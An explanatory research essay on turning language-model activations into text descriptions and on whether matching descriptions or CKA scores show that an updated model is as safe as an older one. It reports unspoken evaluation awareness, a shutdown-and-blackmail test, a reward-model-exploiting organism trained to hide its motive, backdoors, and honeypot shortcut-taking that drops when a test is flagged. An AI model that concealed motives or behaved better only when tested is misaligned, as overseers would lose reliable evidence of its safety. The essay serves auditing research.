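Whether a feature can be described depends on the length limit and the reader. Without a limit, anyone could describe any activation by writing out its 3,584 numbers, but the list would take far more than 500 tokens and wouldn't help a reader. The limit also matters when there is no word for a concept, because the description then has to explain it. If each explanation takes a paragraph, a description has room for only a few such concepts.

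*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) later taught Gemma 3 4B new words by adding each one to its vocabulary and training only that word's embedding. For each word, the training prompts asked for the kind of answer it named, and the example responses all shared one trait, such as being short or flattering.

They then asked the model what the word meant. The model suggested single-word synonyms and answered twelve questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed those answers into a description. To test the description and the synonyms, the researchers put each in the prompt in place of the new word. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each one closed. A figure above 100% means the trait became stronger than in the examples.

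| Trait | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, which supports the view that several sentences can replace a missing word. But the test was easy, because all seven traits already have plain English names. In the fourth row, the model's description didn't work nearly as well as the new word, even though "use the word 'like' a lot" is plain English. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up on how often "like" appeared in the answers, not on any explanation of the word.

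Some of the synonyms worked for machines but would mean little to a person. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate model, from 37 sentences to 4. If text similarity is used to compare one model's description containing "lack" with another's containing "brief", an embedding model may rate them as quite different even though the two words have similar effects.

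They also tried a trait that people would struggle to recognise. A response has the trait if Gemini assigns it a higher probability than the model's usual answer. With a trained word, 66.7% of responses had the trait, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The trait can still be put into words, because it has an exact mathematical definition, but there is no description that a reader could apply by eye.

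### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

A better test would use concepts that people didn't already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that explained its choice of plan, then filtered the results twice. The first filter kept only concepts that could be taught to another network through example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only those that were easier to rebuild from directions found in AlphaZero's games than from directions found in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

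Schut and colleagues note that communicating such concepts may require new language. They avoided the problem by teaching four top grandmasters through examples. Each player first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
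|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each test had only 12 to 16 positions, and the smallest gain was one position. The positions may also have varied in difficulty. Still, the results suggest that examples can convey a concept that nobody has a word for.

Existing words were useful once players had seen AlphaZero's calculations. One grandmaster, who had chosen a natural bishop move where AlphaZero preferred a more provocative one, then explained in ordinary chess terms that the provocative move tempts Black into a pawn advance, which spoils one of Black's plans and gives White a target. This explanation may be incomplete, because it covers one position and the concept is a direction that applies to many. For an unfamiliar feature, giving examples with the description would be safer than giving either alone.

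### When the describer is at fault

A concept may be missing from a description only because the describer couldn't express it. Some describers, known as lenses, list the single tokens that an activation most favours. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B had to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. One lens ranked "black" eighth but couldn't list "black hole", which takes two tokens.

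Concept Lens, a method from Gong and colleagues, uses such tokens as clues. The model proposes longer phrases that begin with them, and the method scores each phrase by how well it matches the activation. The researchers tested this on 2,400 sentences that only hinted at an intermediate concept, using five models and two lenses. The right phrase reached the top ten for 23% to 62% of the sentences, depending on the model and lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, this rose to between 80% and 99%. So most failures happened because the method never proposed the right phrase, even though English had one that matched the activation.

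To investigate an apparent gap in vocabulary, a researcher can collect phrases from people and several models and check whether any matches the activation. If none does, but a newly trained word reproduces the behaviour, a missing word is a plausible explanation. It can't be proven, because someone may still think of the right phrase.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information is in a form the model can't put into words, even though a person who knew about it could. The trigger of a backdoor may be one example. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, so it might have the same limitation. They call this concern speculative and say it hasn't been a barrier in their audits so far.

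### Circles and helices

Features that involve several directions at once might seem harder to describe. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day k lies at roughly

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift can split it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can count as two separate features, but the coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Engels and colleagues' interventions on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that the models use it to answer questions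 such as which day comes two days after Monday.

An SAE label for one direction in this circle would make little sense by itself, but the formula above describes the whole arrangement in one line. The same goes for numbers. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the models combine their helices into the helix for the sum. A simple helix that repeats every ten would put the number n at

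(n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

so 3 and 13 would share a position on the circle but differ in height. Features like these require mathematics, not new words.

A simple formula can leave out part of a representation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits a helix to a model's representation of its running character count, which helps the model decide where to break a line. The helix explained 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. Fine-tuning the model to follow an ideal helix raised the 69% to 93%, but the model still misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average. Fine-tuning it on the task raised the fit only to 73% and reduced the average error to 4.6 characters. The two kinds of training differ in other ways, but a closer match to the formula didn't guarantee better performance.

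Ordinary words may describe the weekday feature better than the geometry does. If the circle were continuous, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday should mean something, perhaps Tuesday evening. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "early morning" shift a day's activation slightly towards its neighbour. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B and found that clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

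When Gupta and colleagues then moved the activation halfway to the next day, the hour the model predicted changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction off the ring moved the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven separate clusters after the researchers removed the shift that each context causes equally in all seven days. These results suggest that Llama has seven distinct states and that the space between them is mostly unused, so the seven English names cover the feature well. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are already discrete, and that colours, for example, might be different.

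A description that gives only the day's name would still leave out uncertainty. When a prompt was split evenly between two days, as in "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed in line with one of them but was 21% to 27% closer to the centre of the circle than when the prompt clearly indicated a single day. The description "Monday, but unsure" would capture this difference. Scaling the whole activation to length 1 wouldn't necessarily remove the difference, because the circle accounts for only part of the activation.

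### Structure that no single activation shows

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA reports what an activation encodes at one point. It doesn't report the geometry of the representation, how representations combine across layers, or the algorithm a model uses. Suppose four models each represent the seven days, and a describer correctly names the day every time. The descriptions are identical for all four, but the arrangements could differ completely:

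| How the model arranges the days | Linear CKA with the first row |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced circle in calendar order | 1 |
| All seven equally far from one another | 0.58 |
| Evenly spaced straight line from Monday to Sunday | 0.47 |
| Circle in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday | 0 |

Embedding the descriptions wouldn't reveal the difference. The embedding model may place "Monday" closer to "Tuesday" than to "Friday", but these distances would be the same for all four. Real NLA descriptions often mention what is likely to come next, so they might contain hints about neighbouring days.

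Text can express these arrangements, as the table does, but the descriptions leave them out because the describer processes one activation at a time. A system given all seven activations together could, in principle, report that they form a circle.

Geometric measures keep only part of this structure. A CKA of 0.58 shows that two arrangements differ, but not that one is a circle. With seven points, no measure can determine whether the path between two days is curved or meaningful. Gupta and colleagues had to alter the activations to find out.

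A similarity score also doesn't show how one layer's result leads to the next. Suppose one layer's descriptions mention "Monday" and "two days later", and a later layer's mention "Wednesday". The model might have calculated the answer by moving around a circular representation of the weekdays, or it might have memorised it. Two models that differed in this way could have the same descriptions and a high CKA at both layers. Feucht and colleagues (2026), cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the calculation, so finding a circle doesn't show which method the model used. To find out, researchers have to move the representation to a different point on the circle and see whether the answer changes.

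## Safety-relevant differences that text reveals or hides

Some of the differences that matter most to an auditor don't show in what a model writes. NLA descriptions have revealed an unspoken suspicion that a situation is a test and a motive that a model had learned to conceal. Two models could also differ in ways that leave their descriptions identical. Most of the evidence comes from experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who report no CKA scores for their cases, so any claim about what CKA would show in them is an inference from how it weights variance.

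### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass its safety tests and could still misbehave in ordinary use. Developers mostly look for this suspicion in the text a model writes, so they can miss it if the model never writes it down.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The test is whether the model blackmails him. In one transcript it didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description from the same response included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

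To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and described the activation at each one. A grading model then checked every description for references to testing, and a single reference was enough to count the transcript as aware. The grader had to ignore descriptions that only gave a task's format, such as "Indian chemistry exam format", but it counted "GPQA-style question" because that names a benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

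They applied this to seven alignment and nine capability evaluations. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also measured awareness in real use for comparison. The table combines their figure for Claude Code with the figures in Anthropic's announcement of NLAs.

| Transcripts | Share with awareness in the descriptions |
|---|---|
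| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% |

The 4% is two transcripts out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

These rates depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description has an independent chance p of mentioning a test, then

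share of transcripts that count as aware = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A share of 26% requires a p of only 0.6%. With 500 tokens per transcript, the same p would give 95%, so two models' rates are comparable only if they are measured on the same number of tokens per transcript. The formula also limits how high the grader's false alarm rate can be. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of ordinary conversations would count as aware, but the actual figure is under 1%.

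The method did worst on the blackmail test, the only evaluation where the model wrote about its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. There the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own writing did. Sampling explains part of this, because if the written suspicion takes up 1% of a long response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either, so the NLA can miss a thought even while the model is writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the rates aren't calibrated and are useful only for comparing conditions.

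Two experiments provide decent evidence that the measured rates of awareness move in the right direction. The first used a steering vector, built by subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a matched prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding the vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six. In the second experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

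The activations may represent a belief about being tested, or only that a prompt looks artificial. This distinction matters less for comparing two models than for diagnosing one. If an update makes a model react more strongly to artificial prompts, its test results become a worse guide to its ordinary behaviour, whether or not it believes it is being tested.

A whole-representation score like CKA would probably change very little, as it did with the test marker. But researchers can also use the steering vector for a more targeted geometric measurement of how far a model's activations extend along its direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that linear classifiers might detect unspoken awareness too. Both approaches require someone to have already thought of testing for it.

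### Internal readouts in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, some of which the model did not verbalize. It also reports that when the model took reckless actions for a user, interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules. Another model might take the same actions by mistake. The two models' action logs would match, but descriptions of their activations might differ.

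In the November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judging model scores it from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect test awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

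The 43% isn't comparable with the 26% on SWE-bench Verified, because its definition requires an effect on behaviour and doesn't restrict the readouts to NLA text. cheema complains that the card gives little or no indication of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. A rise from 35% to 43% could mean that the model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, or only that it mentions the test while making a choice it would have made anyway.

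Written reasoning is becoming less informative, which makes internal readouts more important. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### A hidden motive

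Chat models often learn partly from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, whose hidden motive is to exploit the flaws of reward models. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fake Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the organism to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

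Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this organism with an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the earlier research. The agent could talk to the organism and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to establish that the organism had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing the chocolate wasn't enough. Neither the NLA nor the SAE was trained on the invented documents.

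Without access to the organism's training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate and found this described as one of the "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

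The NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. It also didn't help when they could search only the early training data, because a search for "reward model" turned up the invented documents almost immediately. When agents could search all the training data, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected misalignment to come from, and the NLA helped again. It therefore helped most when agents had no training data or searched the wrong stages.

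A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for a single audit. If ten independent audits each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to work out which reports were right.

The successful NLA described a layer just before the model's midpoint. NLAs trained on layers two-thirds of the way through the model missed the motive. Earlier work on the organism also found no SAE features for the motive at later layers, so those layers may no longer contain the information in a readable form.

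A second model could learn the same 47 habits from odd examples without learning anything about reward models. At the later layer, both models' descriptions might mention only chocolate. But the models would differ greatly in safety, because the organism, unlike the second model, could be expected to act on the five listed preferences that its later training left out and on any new ones it read about.

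CKA between the organism and the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would presumably be below 1 at both layers because the training changed many things, but the score wouldn't distinguish the motive from the habits.

### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor's trigger might be an odd phrase in the prompt, and its payload is what the model does in response. Suppose models A and B are identical except that B has a backdoor. As in the test marker example, A's activations vary along two directions with variance 100 each. The trigger appears in one of 1,000 prompts and moves B's activation by 100 along a third direction. The variance of that direction is

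0.001 × 0.999 × 100² ≈ 10

This is the same as the test marker's variance, so CKA is again about 0.9975. But the one activation has moved by ten times the standard deviation of either shared direction. Listing the distance between A's and B's activations for each prompt would make this shift obvious, but pooling the prompts into one score hides it. If no prompt contains the trigger, every distance is zero, and a shared describer would give the same descriptions for A and B, apart from random sampling.

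When the trigger is present, a description might mention the payload, since the model is preparing to carry it out. But it might omit the trigger if, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate, a model can't always put its own trigger into words.

Text can also reproduce a direction instead of describing it. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a language model to write passages whose activations point as closely as possible along a given direction. Anyone can check a passage by running it through the original model, which isn't possible with an NLA's explanation. The version for Qwen3.6-27B rebuilds unseen activations better than an NLA and can write passages that activate 89% of SAE features that weren't in its training data.

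Feng reports that the method recovers backdoor payloads more often than a search through existing text, but this result doesn't cover triggers. In principle, generated passages could contain a trigger that the model can't describe, because a passage only has to activate the direction. But the auditor would already need that direction, and it may never be active on ordinary prompts.

### Preferences learned from lists of numbers

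In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 7B a preference for cats by fine-tuning it on data in which a reader would find only sequences of numbers.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* applies the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) to this model. ADL drew words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" from the average activation difference on unrelated web text. In the paper's example, the agent concluded that the fine-tuning was about cats and pets, and received the top grade of 5. The evidence comes from a single organism, the only public one that reliably showed the preference it was meant to learn.

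The paper suggests that such traces generally come from a concept shared by all the fine-tuning examples. If this one does, the numbers must encode the preference in patterns that a reader wouldn't notice.

CKA is badly suited to this case because it subtracts each neuron's average, which removes any shift that is the same for every input. If the shift that ADL found were constant, CKA, CCA and SVCCA would all be 1, however large the shift was. The average distance between paired activations would reveal the shift, but not its connection to cats.

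Separate descriptions of the two models might not mention cats, though nobody seems to have tested this on the cat organism. If every description of the fine-tuned model did mention cats, subtracting the mismatched average could cancel the effect of those mentions, much as centering in CKA removes a constant offset.

### The same description at a different strength

Fine-tuning can make a tendency stronger or weaker without changing what it is. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B that Zhu and colleagues tested fulfilled 25.3% of harmful requests, up from 13.3%. As a simplified model of this, suppose the network computes a number s for each request and refuses with probability

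P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

If s were the same for every harmful request, it would have fallen by 42%, from about 1.87 to 1.08. It would still be positive, so "leaning towards refusal" would be an accurate description both before and after, even though the model had become nearly twice as likely to help.

CCA would also miss this if the change only shrank one direction, because CCA ignores stretching and shrinking. CKA would change slightly, by an amount that depends on how much of the variance that direction accounts for.

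In the experiment that rewarded even numbers, larger rewards made Claude Opus 4.6 more likely to give even answers. The description "even numbers are rewarded" would be true of the prompt at every reward size, so it wouldn't capture this difference. The published descriptions show the model considering both odd and even answers without having settled on one, but not how likely each is.

Counting how often a claim appears across many descriptions can measure the strength of a tendency better than reading one description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtracted the evaluation-awareness vector at increasing strengths on nine alignment evaluations. Six showed almost no awareness before steering. On the other three, the share of transcripts whose descriptions mentioned awareness fell steadily as the steering got stronger. An auditor could therefore look for changes in how often a claim appears,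 but without calibration, a 50% drop in mentions wouldn't mean that the tendency had halved.

### Behaviour missing from the test inputs

Suppose an updated model misbehaves on one request in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing all of these. The sample would need about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Describing one activation per request for two models, at 500 tokens per description, would take 30 million tokens. Even then, only a few pairs of descriptions would differ because of the misbehaviour, too few to affect the average.

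A larger sample doesn't help if the model recognises that the inputs are tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two Claude models in a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, no extra line | Took the shortcut, with the extra line |
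|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model looks better in both columns, but the extra label line doubles its apparent improvement, from 23 percentage points to 46. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an unintentionally flawed task from an ordinary benchmark.

Comparing internal representations on labelled tests would have the same problem, because the activations would come from a model that had been told it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

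### A describer copied from the model under audit

The NLA in the hidden-motive audit started from the organism's own weights, which may be why its descriptions sometimes named the fake Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the NLA drawing out knowledge the organism has.

The verbalizer's copied knowledge might also enter a description when the activation doesn't contain it. One control would be to feed activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which never learned about the study, to the same verbalizer. If the study still appeared in the descriptions, it would have come from the verbalizer.

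For an untrusted model, the greater worry is a topic that never appears in the descriptions. If the model can't put something into words, its copy may not be able to either, and descriptions of the updated model would then match those of an older version that lacks the topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer might describe something honestly even if the model itself would lie when asked, because the verbalizer's reward depends on describing the activation completely. But that reward gives little weight to anything that accounts for only a small part of the activation.

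Starting from an older copy reduces the risk. Anthropic's NLAs for its frontier models typically start from versions with little or no reinforcement learning. These versions can't contain anything the model learned afterwards, but they share what it learned in earlier training, which is when the organism learned about the fake study.

CKA doesn't depend on a describer, so it avoids this problem. Training can also make a model's internal readouts misleading, whether they are numbers or text.

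### Do matching descriptions show equal safety?

An auditor who has already examined model A might want to clear an updated model, B, because the descriptions of their activations match. The argument would go like this:

1. On the chosen inputs, the descriptions of A's and B's activations match.
2. If the descriptions match, the activations contain the same safety-relevant information.
3. If the activations contain the same information, both models use it in the same way.
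4. If both models use it in the same way on the chosen inputs, they will behave equally safely in deployment.
5. So B is as safe as A.

An auditor can check the first premise if they look at individual pairs and counts of claims as well as the average. The other three can fail. The blackmail test is evidence against the second, because the descriptions omitted a suspicion that the model was writing down at the time. The third fails for the models Zhu and colleagues studied. After fine-tuning, those models' activations still showed whether a request was harmful, but a classifier could no longer predict refusal from them. A backdoor makes the fourth premise false whenever the trigger is missing from the inputs, and Fable 5.2's response to one extra line suggests that this premise can also fail without a backdoor.

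A weaker version of the argument survives. Matching descriptions make equal safety somewhat more likely, by an amount that depends on how often the method finds a problem that is really there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B has acquired a hidden motive, and that an audit would find it 13% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to

0.1 × 0.87 / (0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9) ≈ 8.8%

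If the audit found the motive 90% of the time, the chance would fall to 1.1%. The 13% comes from one organism and a demanding standard for success, so it may not apply to other models. Still, a clean result means little unless the detection rate is known.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns that a regulator who believes these descriptions reveal a model's true thoughts could treat the absence of one as clearing the model. It adds that the advice to confirm descriptions by other means is hardest to follow where it matters most, in production models. Researchers can check a description of a model organism's hidden motive because someone planted that motive, but they have no known answer to check against in a production model.

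For the most part, geometric scores support the inference no better than text does. A CKA of 0.9975 is compatible with a test marker or a backdoor, and even a perfect score can hide a constant shift. Geometric scores also depend on the chosen inputs, so using them doesn't make the fourth premise any safer.

If two models' activations on an input are exactly equal at every token of some layer, and all later layers are identical, the models must give the same output probabilities for that input. Geometric comparison can therefore establish that the outputs match, which no description could do. But almost any real update changes the activations, so this guarantee rarely applies.

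A mismatch between representations is more useful when described in words than when measured as a drop in CKA, because the words can suggest a particular test. For example, if only model B's descriptions mention reward-model biases, an auditor can test whether B acts on biases that its training never covered.

| Difference between the models | CKA | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken suspicion of a test | Probably a small drop (inferred) | Often reveal it, but missed it next to written suspicion in the blackmail test (measured) |
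| Hidden motive, layer just before the midpoint | A drop that doesn't identify the motive (inferred) | Helped auditors find it in 12–15% of audits (measured) |
| Hidden motive, layer two-thirds through | A drop that doesn't identify the motive (inferred) | Mention some of the habits but not the motive (measured) |
| Backdoor, no trigger in the inputs | 1 if the models are otherwise identical (calculated) | Same apart from random sampling (inferred) |
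| Backdoor, trigger in one prompt of 1,000 | 0.9975 in the example (calculated) | May mention the payload but not the trigger (speculative) |
| Preference learned from numbers | 1 if the shift is constant (calculated) | Words for the average difference reveal it (measured on one model); separate descriptions might not (inferred) |
| Weaker or stronger tendency | Little change if the direction has low variance (inferred) | Single descriptions may match (inferred); counts can change (measured with steering) |
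| Rare behaviour absent from the inputs | No sign of it unless it also affects other inputs (inferred) | No sign of it unless it also affects other inputs (inferred) |
| Topic the describer can't put into words | Doesn't depend on the describer, but may barely change (inferred) | May match (speculative) |
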